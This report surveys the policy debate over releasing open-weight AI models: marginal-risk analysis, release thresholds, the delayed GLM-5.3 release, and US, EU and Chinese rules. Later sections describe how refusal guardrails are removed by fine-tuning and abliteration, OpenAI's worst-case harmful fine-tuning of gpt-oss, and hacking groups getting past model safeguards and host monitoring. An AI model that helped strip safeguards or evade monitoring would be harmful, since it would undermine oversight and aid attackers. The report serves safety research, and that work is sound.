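Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about where to put defences. They think guardrails in models will always be weak because the harm in a request often depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might collect facts from social media, pick a target and ask a model for a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same request, so a model that refuses it to avoid helping criminals would also refuse honest users.

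A phishing email still has to get past a spam filter. If it does, training can make the employee suspicious of it, the browser can warn the employee about the false website, and the operating system can block the intruder. For biological weapons, the equivalents are controls on dangerous materials and equipment, and checks by the companies that make synthetic DNA. These defences work whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or none.

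Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which covers policies, such as bans on open weights, that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so a theft of weights or a cheaper way to train models could leave society exposed. It may also draw attention away from the defences society would then need. In their 2026 essay, they estimate that restrictions can give defenders at most a few months, and say defenders should use any such time to prepare. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also treats adaptation as a way to build resilience and proposes a three-step cycle for it.

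This argument can hold even if release adds harm. Narayanan and Kapoor list the release of an open-weight model among the shocks that a resilient society should be able to withstand. They claim that restriction has greater downsides and protects less than stronger defences would.

The two approaches can work together, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run and that good testing before release could give defenders more time, but they reject a lasting attempt at containment.

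Resilience also has to be built before it can replace other protections. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it underwhelming and do not expect a smooth transition. They recall that when computer attacks were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, still described resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Much of the cost falls on the targets, such as hospitals that need new security teams, rather than on the developers that release the models.

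Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open releases is also conditional. They do not expect AI to become an uncontrollable superintelligence, but they concede that if it did, open releases would make it harder to contain. They therefore advise policymakers to promote such releases cautiously and be ready to change course, though a change could only affect later models.

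## The case for judging each release by the harm it adds

Some people judge each release separately instead of being for or against open weights in general. They think a developer should release a model if the benefits exceed the marginal risk, which may be large for one model and close to zero for the next. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper's 25 authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, who later argued for wide distribution, and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open-weight models. But people who worry about release also use the idea of marginal risk, and much of the disagreement is about how to apply it.

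### A difference between two forecasts

As a formula, marginal risk is:

*E*(harm with the release) − *E*(harm without it)

Expected harm is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The developer has to forecast both the harms and the probabilities when deciding whether to release the model. People can later observe what happened after the release, but not what would have happened without it.

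Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people a year try to break into company networks, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $10 million a year. If a release raises the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $15 million, so the marginal risk is $5 million a year. If the release also led 2,000 more people to try, the harm would be $18 million and the marginal risk $8 million.

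Suppose defenders use the released model to fix weaknesses, which cuts the attackers' success rate by a third. The rate falls back to 2%, and the marginal risk falls to zero. But the marginal risk is zero only if the defenders needed the weights to make those fixes. If they would have made the same fixes with a closed model, the success rate without the release would also have fallen by a third, reducing the harm to about $6.7 million. The release would still add about $3.3 million in harm.

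Suppose the release also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, 20 times the added harm from ordinary break-ins, and repairs to company networks may not reduce it. Two analysts could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions if one puts that chance at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in a million.

### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their method on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out how someone might attack a system. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

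1. **Identify the threat.** Who are the attackers, what resources do they have, and how would they use the model?
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** How much of this harm happens without open-weight models?
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** What does the model add to the tools attackers already have, and do existing defences stop it?
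5. **Judge how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Defences may improve in response, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, the analyst may be assuming that models will improve slowly.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for it, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. In February 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models for such searches, and they expected language models to improve the defenders' tools. They judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. For sexual deepfakes, however, they found a considerable marginal risk.

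The low estimate for software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. It also covered only one part of hacking, since Kapoor and colleagues say that writing malicious software needs a separate analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. One was the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, which discussed cyberattacks without giving evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study may still be right. But it can't show by itself that open weights increase harm, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the marginal risk is small.

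The method does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh the added harm against the benefits, or to count what society loses if the developer keeps the weights private. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### How the US government used the idea

The US government took up marginal risk in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had ordered. NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is part of the Commerce Department. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

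- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or less capable AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition reflects what a government can still change, because a new restriction does not remove old copies. But NTIA warned that having one unsafe model already available does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

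NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act when a risk crossed one.

An appendix to NTIA's report uses a grid to show how this might work for a weapon that someone could build with a model's help. Officials would ask how hard the materials are to get and how much training a person needs to build the weapon with the model, from a specialised doctorate down to no special education. If only people with doctorates could build it, and the materials were heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. If people with a relevant master's degree could build it with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, the government would consider restricting either the materials or that class of models. If an average person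 could build it even though the materials were heavily regulated, the only option in the grid is to restrict models. NTIA presents the grid as an illustration, and setting real thresholds would require experts on each weapon.

With this approach, the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive too late, because most research covers models that are already public. NTIA proposed testing the best closed models, because open-weight models would probably match them within months or years, a lag it called the "policymaking runway". It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that required NTIA's report.

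### Compared with what?

The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline an analyst compares it with. Suppose attackers would cause $10 million of harm if the developer shelved a model, $13 million if it sold access through a closed service, and $15 million if it published the weights. Publishing adds $5 million compared with shelving but only $2 million compared with the closed service. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison but warn analysts not to assume that the closed service would be safe, since people also get past its guardrails.

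Developers often use the models already available as the baseline for judging added harm. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as harmful as possible and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and object that OpenAI made the judgement under its own rules without outside oversight. They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

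Comparing each release with the level of harm just before it can hide a large total increase. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release increases harm by 10%. A rule that permits any increase below 15% would allow all ten, but harm would end at 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level.

A fixed baseline limits the total harm added by successive releases. If harm could not rise more than 50% above its level on a certain date, four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. The fifth developer could reasonably complain that it was being penalized for the first four, and stopping it would prevent only the harm its own model would add. A baseline that moves with each release is the right one for measuring what a single decision changes, but someone also has to monitor total harm. Tse and colleagues advise developers to check periodically whether the total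 has risen enough to justify a stricter threshold.

A rival's plans complicate the baseline further. If a release adds $5 million of harm a year, but a rival would have published an equal model three months later, only about $1.25 million counts against the release. This figure depends on a forecast of the rival's plans, and the developer that wants to publish usually makes that forecast. The rival may also decide to publish because the first developer did. And some of the harm in those three months would not have happened if the rival's model had come out first, for example if a hospital was about to repair the flaw that let the attackers in.

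### Thresholds

A threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, at which a developer or government changes what it does. Unlike a comparison with existing models, a threshold need not move whenever someone publishes a new model. The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under this framework, a developer may publish the weights of a green model with ordinary documentation, but should restrict a yellow model or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red one.

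Tse and colleagues place a model by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the resulting harm. They ask for an overall judgement and give no formula. Because society's defences are part of the judgement, a model could be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable later.

Some argue that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models. A developer can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but has to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced team could make from it, since anyone might then download that version.

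Under the framework, how much testing a model needs still depends on its marginal risk. A model that is more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs much less.

Thresholds and marginal risk can lead to different decisions about a release. Suppose a new model exceeds the threshold, but an equally dangerous one has been public for a month. Publishing the new model may add almost no harm, yet under the threshold the developer should withhold it. One reason to follow the threshold anyway is that thresholds prevent harm mainly when every developer follows them. If every developer had, the earlier model would not be public either.

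Under the framework, developers apply the threshold to their own models, and a company that wants to publish a model has a reason to rate it green. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggest that in high-stakes fields, some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes, an arrangement they compare to restricted medical databases. But a database can record who views what, while a verified user who downloads weights can leak them.

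### Using the delay

Even a well-enforced threshold may not hold for long. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

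She asks readers to imagine that building nuclear weapons took less uranium each year. Governments could at first watch a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also note that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, and were enforceable partly because the weapons depend on a scarce physical material. They therefore want strong justification for any comparable controls on AI.

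Toner does not conclude that developers should publish everything at once. She calls the lag between closed and open-weight models an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, power grid operators could strengthen their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment or require DNA suppliers to screen orders. She offers these only as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

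A simple model shows what the buffer is worth. Suppose an ability would add harm *h* each month if attackers had it and defenders were unprepared. Defenders need *D* months to prepare once a closed model first shows the ability, and open-weight models match it after *L* months. If *D* is longer than *L*, the added harm is roughly

*h* × (*D* − *L*)

If *D* is 12 months and *L* is 5 months, society is exposed for 7 months. Delaying the release by 3 months cuts this to 4. Preparing 3 months faster has the same effect without keeping the model from honest users. But if nobody starts preparing, the delay only postpones the harm.

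Toner favours limited delays before new abilities become freely available, to give defenders more time to prepare. She also wants better forecasts so that they can start earlier. By 2025, she thought tests already showed that models would soon help novices create known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun.

She also says the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. AISI already puts the lag for hacking at only a few months, and large organisations can take longer than that to replace old software.

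Trusted-access programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already give some defenders a head start. The companies chose who took part, but CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

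### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 shows how a developer of open-weight models can apply these ideas. According to KrASIA, Z.ai said when it introduced the model on 14 August 2026 that it would use the roughly two-week delay to run more security checks and strengthen the safeguards.

Z.ai gave an unusual reason for the delay: the model had become better at hacking than the company had planned. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model's documentation describes abilities that developed faster than expected. Z.ai had built the model by training GLM-5.2 further, mostly on long programming tasks. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

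GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could in principle have made a similar improvement. Toner worried about a similar situation, in which a new technique makes an already published model more dangerous.

In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights before. Concordia later wrote the November framework with Z.ai, and the framework cites this release as an example of good practice, so neither the remark nor the framework is an independent judgement.

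Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement covers some of the largest cloud companies, but not smaller hosts or people who run the model privately.

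How much the release added depends on the baseline. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 was a large step up from what anyone could already download. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, so the ability was not new, but Anthropic restricted access to that model. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, which suggests that defenders gained a good deal too. None of these scores measures marginal risk, because they don't show how many more attacks will succeed or how many flaws defenders will fix first.

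The delay probably reduced the harm only a little. It gave Z.ai and its partners time to test the model, and they could have stopped the release if they had found something worse. But two weeks is very little time for the rest of the world to repair its software. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these do nothing on a private copy. Anthropic later found in tests that people could easily bypass the model's safeguards.

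OpenAI and Anthropic can keep vetting the users of their best hacking models indefinitely, but a developer that intends to publish its model can vet users only until it does. Staged release therefore gives that developer a chance to change its mind but no lasting control.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of models under free and open-source licences from some requirements, such as certain documentation. They lose this exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

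The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, so the code encourages them to focus on safeguards beforehand and to tell downstream parties about the risks. Tse and colleagues explain that a downstream party can also take on a developer's duties if it significantly changes a model's abilities or risks. A company that adapts a model for sale has reason to comply, but someone who posts a modified model anonymously probably won't.

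The EU's threshold is easier to apply than an estimate of marginal risk, because it requires counting the operations used in training rather than predicting future crimes. But the count is only a rough guide to danger. NTIA noted that the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. GLM-5.3 has the same number of weights as GLM-5.2 but more than doubled its score on ExploitBench.

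The United States uses a different criterion. In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that the government wanted to test only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities before release, and that developers would submit them voluntarily (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). American open-weight models were exempt.

Exempting American open-weight models from testing before release is hard to justify by marginal risk, because a test is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The exemption does little harm while these models are well behind the frontier, but a rule based on ability would also exempt them for now and would cover any that caught up. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the government had not published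 its framework by mid-October, and it remained unclear which models were covered.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its AI safety framework in September. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends setting clearer rules on prohibited uses and having developers and open-source communities tell users about a model's risks.

American lawyers and lobbyists were meanwhile debating stricter measures. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business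 Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers on 2 December to preserve that access, citing lower costs among the benefits.

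## Whether guardrails can be made to survive release

Most of the dispute would end if guardrails stayed in a model after people downloaded it. Hospitals and researchers could use the weights, and a criminal who downloaded them would get no more help than from a closed service that refused him. Some disagreement would remain. Security teams would lose a useful tool if a model permanently refused to look for flaws in software. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free program for removing refusals, objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

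A guardrail can be useful even if it can be broken, as long as breaking it is harder for an attacker than his next best option, such as using a different model. Trained refusals are far too easy to break to meet this standard. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better in biology, but it probably can't do much to prevent a model from being used for hacking.

### Why refusals come off easily

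A model learns most of what it knows before the developer trains it to refuse. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a request for a poison, but the model keeps the chemistry it has already learned, so a person who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach it anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused.

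Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's guardrails once took a senior data scientist, but that anyone can now do it on a $400 laptop. His claim can only be true of small models, but one person with better machines can remove the guardrails from a large model and share the modified copy.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much ability refusals were hiding. They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They tested the models as released and again after removing their refusals. One test counted how often a model complied with requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Another used harmless multiple-choice questions on related knowledge and counted the correct answers. Multiplying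 the two rates gives a rough score for dangerous ability:

score = share of requests obeyed × share of questions answered correctly

The "safety gap" is the score without refusals minus the score with them.

In biology, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests as released, and with up to 95% once the refusals were removed. Their knowledge scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that refusal training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Those scores rose with model size, from about 55% at 1 billion weights to about 85% at 405 billion. If we assume for simplicity that compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, the gap between the original and modified versions would be the knowledge score times 0.90. That is about 0.50 (0.55 × 0.90) for the smallest Llama and about 0.77 (0.85 × 0.90) for the largest. The gap also widened with size in the Qwen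 family.

With refusals in place, the score stayed roughly flat as the models grew, because the larger models contained more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would have missed the increase in danger.

The scores are crude, though. Dombrowski and colleagues had no expert answers to the dangerous requests, so they measured whether a model complied, not whether its advice would work. A model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. The multiple-choice test also overstates what models know. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a score of 55% may reflect little real knowledge. The trend with model size is more believable than any single score, although it comes from only two model families.

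### Attempts to make refusals last

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, and to make finished models forget dangerous knowledge. They often measure durability in fine-tuning steps. Each step adjusts the model's weights once after a small batch of examples. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The more durable defences also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

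Several hundred steps is a weak barrier, because someone with the machines, code and skill to run a hundred steps can leave the program running. Defences are also hard to compare, because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and reports the results of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

A developer could also hold back part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model between the user's machine and the developer's server, so that neither can run it alone. This is slow because the two machines have to exchange data for every fragment of text, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far smaller than the capable models this report covers. Casper and colleagues see such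 methods as possible steps towards a full release, but the methods would not satisfy people who want open weights so that a developer can't cut off their access.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

If refusals won't last, a developer needs to know how dangerous its model would be without them. In a worst-case test, the developer trains its own model to be harmful and measures the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

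OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level of danger OpenAI calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled team of attackers that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still do as well on general tests as before.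 They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking, with access to a browser and a command line.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and in biology also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
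|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
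| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Break-ins on five simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every time | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use the browser. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model's score on the professional puzzles rose only slightly, by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused a task in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed through mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in published code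 might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably reveal the attack.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release.

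The comparison with open-weight rivals probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to them, because Wallace and colleagues trained only their own model for harm. The same training might have made the rivals more dangerous too. This supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, but it is less reassuring about the total risk from successive releases, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

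The test can't show what attackers will be able to do with tools that don't exist yet. Wallace and colleagues gave the model fairly simple tools, and they acknowledge that the model might do better with specialised hacking software or a program that divides the work among several agents. Many of the model's hacking failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use, which later programs might correct.

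The test also does not cover attackers with more money or better data. A state could collect examples that OpenAI lacked, such as previously unknown flaws in real software, or repeat part of the main training with the missing biology included. Further training can matter a great deal, as it did when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Despite its name, a worst-case test sets only a lower limit on how dangerous a model can become, because another team might get further than OpenAI's did.

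### Leaving dangerous material out

A more promising defence is for the developer to remove documents that teach dangerous knowledge from the data before training the model. The model then has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover, so the attacker has to teach it.

OpenAI tried a mild form of training-data filtering with gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous text and used only about half as much of several biology datasets. The model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, apparently because the remaining data was plenty to learn from.

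O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, filtered more strictly. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. A simple program searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document the program flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

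The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, in which they could not compare the possible answers, but they did as well as an unfiltered model in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, on the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training, and had lasted more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

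Ten thousand steps is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The dangerous-knowledge datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble something comparable. This would stop many amateurs, but not a state, and the protection would last only until someone assembled the material, retrained the model and posted it.

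An attacker can also give the model the missing information when asking a question. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. A further defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, made them worse at using the supplied text. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

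It is unclear how much this weakness would help a real attacker. A person who has already found the right paper could read it without a model. The danger is greater if the model can find the papers itself. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, so a model with no background in the subject may also search badly. They knew of no test of this in large models.

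Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive or willing to help a criminal without any special knowledge. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. A developer that filters its data would therefore still need refusals for many kinds of misuse.

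These experiments used small models that could not hold a conversation, and measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A larger model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, and Casper and colleagues call for research on whether this happens. The strict filter also discarded many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to biologists. Filtering does nothing about models that are already public. An attacker will prefer an unfiltered model if one is good enough, so the benefit depends on how many developers filter and how quickly older models become obsolete.

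### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Hacking is a harder case because much of the skill is ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does and identify what its author overlooked. Fixing a bug takes the same abilities. A developer could leave guides to breaking into computers out of the training data, but could hardly leave out code and still sell the model to programmers.

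Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an open question for filtering. The evidence so far is discouraging for filtering. GLM-5.3 became unexpectedly better at hacking after training mostly on programming tasks. The model OpenAI tested failed more from a lack of general competence than from gaps in its knowledge of hacking. Browsing the web turned up something useful only 4% of the time, although the researchers had blocked pages with solutions and the model often didn't try to browse.

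Filtering might still remove details that a model can't easily work out, such as how a rare industrial control system behaves. But manuals for such systems may be available elsewhere, and an attacker could paste them into a request. A filter strict enough to meaningfully reduce a model's general hacking ability would probably also make it worse at programming, which developers are competing to improve.

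### How many modified models circulate

According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their guardrails removed. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU in May, over 6,000 had one such tag, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts cover different sets of tags, so they don't show how much the number grew between May and July.

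Three days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, a start-up launched a version without the built-in refusals, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The start-up markets this version for offensive hacking and security testing, and says it kept the original's reasoning and programming abilities. The modified model still blocks some content, including sexual material about children.

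These counts measure the supply of modified models, not harm. They depend on the tags that uploaders choose, so they miss models without those tags and can include several versions of the same one. A modified copy of a weak, old model counts as much as a modified GLM-5.3. The totals also don't show how many people use the models or for what. Some users want pornography, and others are tired of refusals to harmless questions. Security researchers use modified models to study attacks, and Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that police might use them to simulate terrorist plots.

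There is some anecdotal evidence of criminal interest. NPR reported that someone in a chat room supporting the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals. Neither case shows that an attack took place, or that the person could not have got the same help elsewhere.

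Even if a modified model contributes to a crime, its marginal risk depends on whether the criminal could have removed the refusals himself. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals removing safeguards for themselves differs from a website offering the modified models to everyone.

Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Similar models remained in November, and the company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only that one.

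## Whether monitoring by a host prevents misuse

Guardrails inside a model rarely survive release, so a developer who publishes the weights mainly gives up the chance to monitor users and stop them. A private copy is almost certainly harder to monitor than a hosted model, but this adds harm only if the host would have caught the users in time to prevent the crime. If hosts miss most attackers, or ban them only after they have stolen the data, release removes little protection.

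### From a suspicious request to a prevented crime

Monitoring prevents a crime only if the host notices the misuse and acts before the damage is done. The user must also be unable to get equally good help elsewhere, and must fail or give up without it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 gangs plan attacks with a hosted model. The host notices 60 of them and bans 30 in time. Half of those 30 find another model that works as well, which leaves 15, and 5 of the 15 carry out the attack without AI. Monitoring has prevented 10 attacks:

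0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.10

The host noticed most of the gangs but prevented only a tenth of the attacks. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of monitoring, because it leaves out the harm avoided when a host stops an attack after five victims instead of fifty, or when people never try because they expect to get caught.

The share of banned users who find a substitute depends partly on which open-weight models exist. Each time a developer publishes a more capable one, an attacker banned from a closed service loses less capability. A release can therefore increase harm by making other companies' monitoring less effective. If hosts have a poor record of preventing misuse, that is partly a result of earlier releases.

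### What hosts notice

Hosts' published accounts show that they notice some misuse. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. Automatic detection seems to work best when the misuse has a distinctive pattern. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes more than 100,000 requests meant to reproduce the reasoning of Google's closed model Gemini, probably to train a copy on the answers. Google's systems countered them automatically.

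It is harder to know what hosts miss. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had carried out attacks between May and August, mostly with Anthropic's Claude and partly with DeepSeek's open-weight models. *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a WIRED article, reports that all four got past the models' safeguards and let their campaigns run unattended for fairly long periods. CrowdStrike could study the groups because they had left their servers open to anyone on the internet. Anthropic may also have noticed some of them, but its monitoring did not stop the groups from breaking into health care organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia.

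Researchers at Cisco Talos, another security group, have collected logs of requests from attackers' own computers. These attackers were running hosted tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*). An experiment on the Firefox browser by the research group Epoch AI triggered no host's safeguards.

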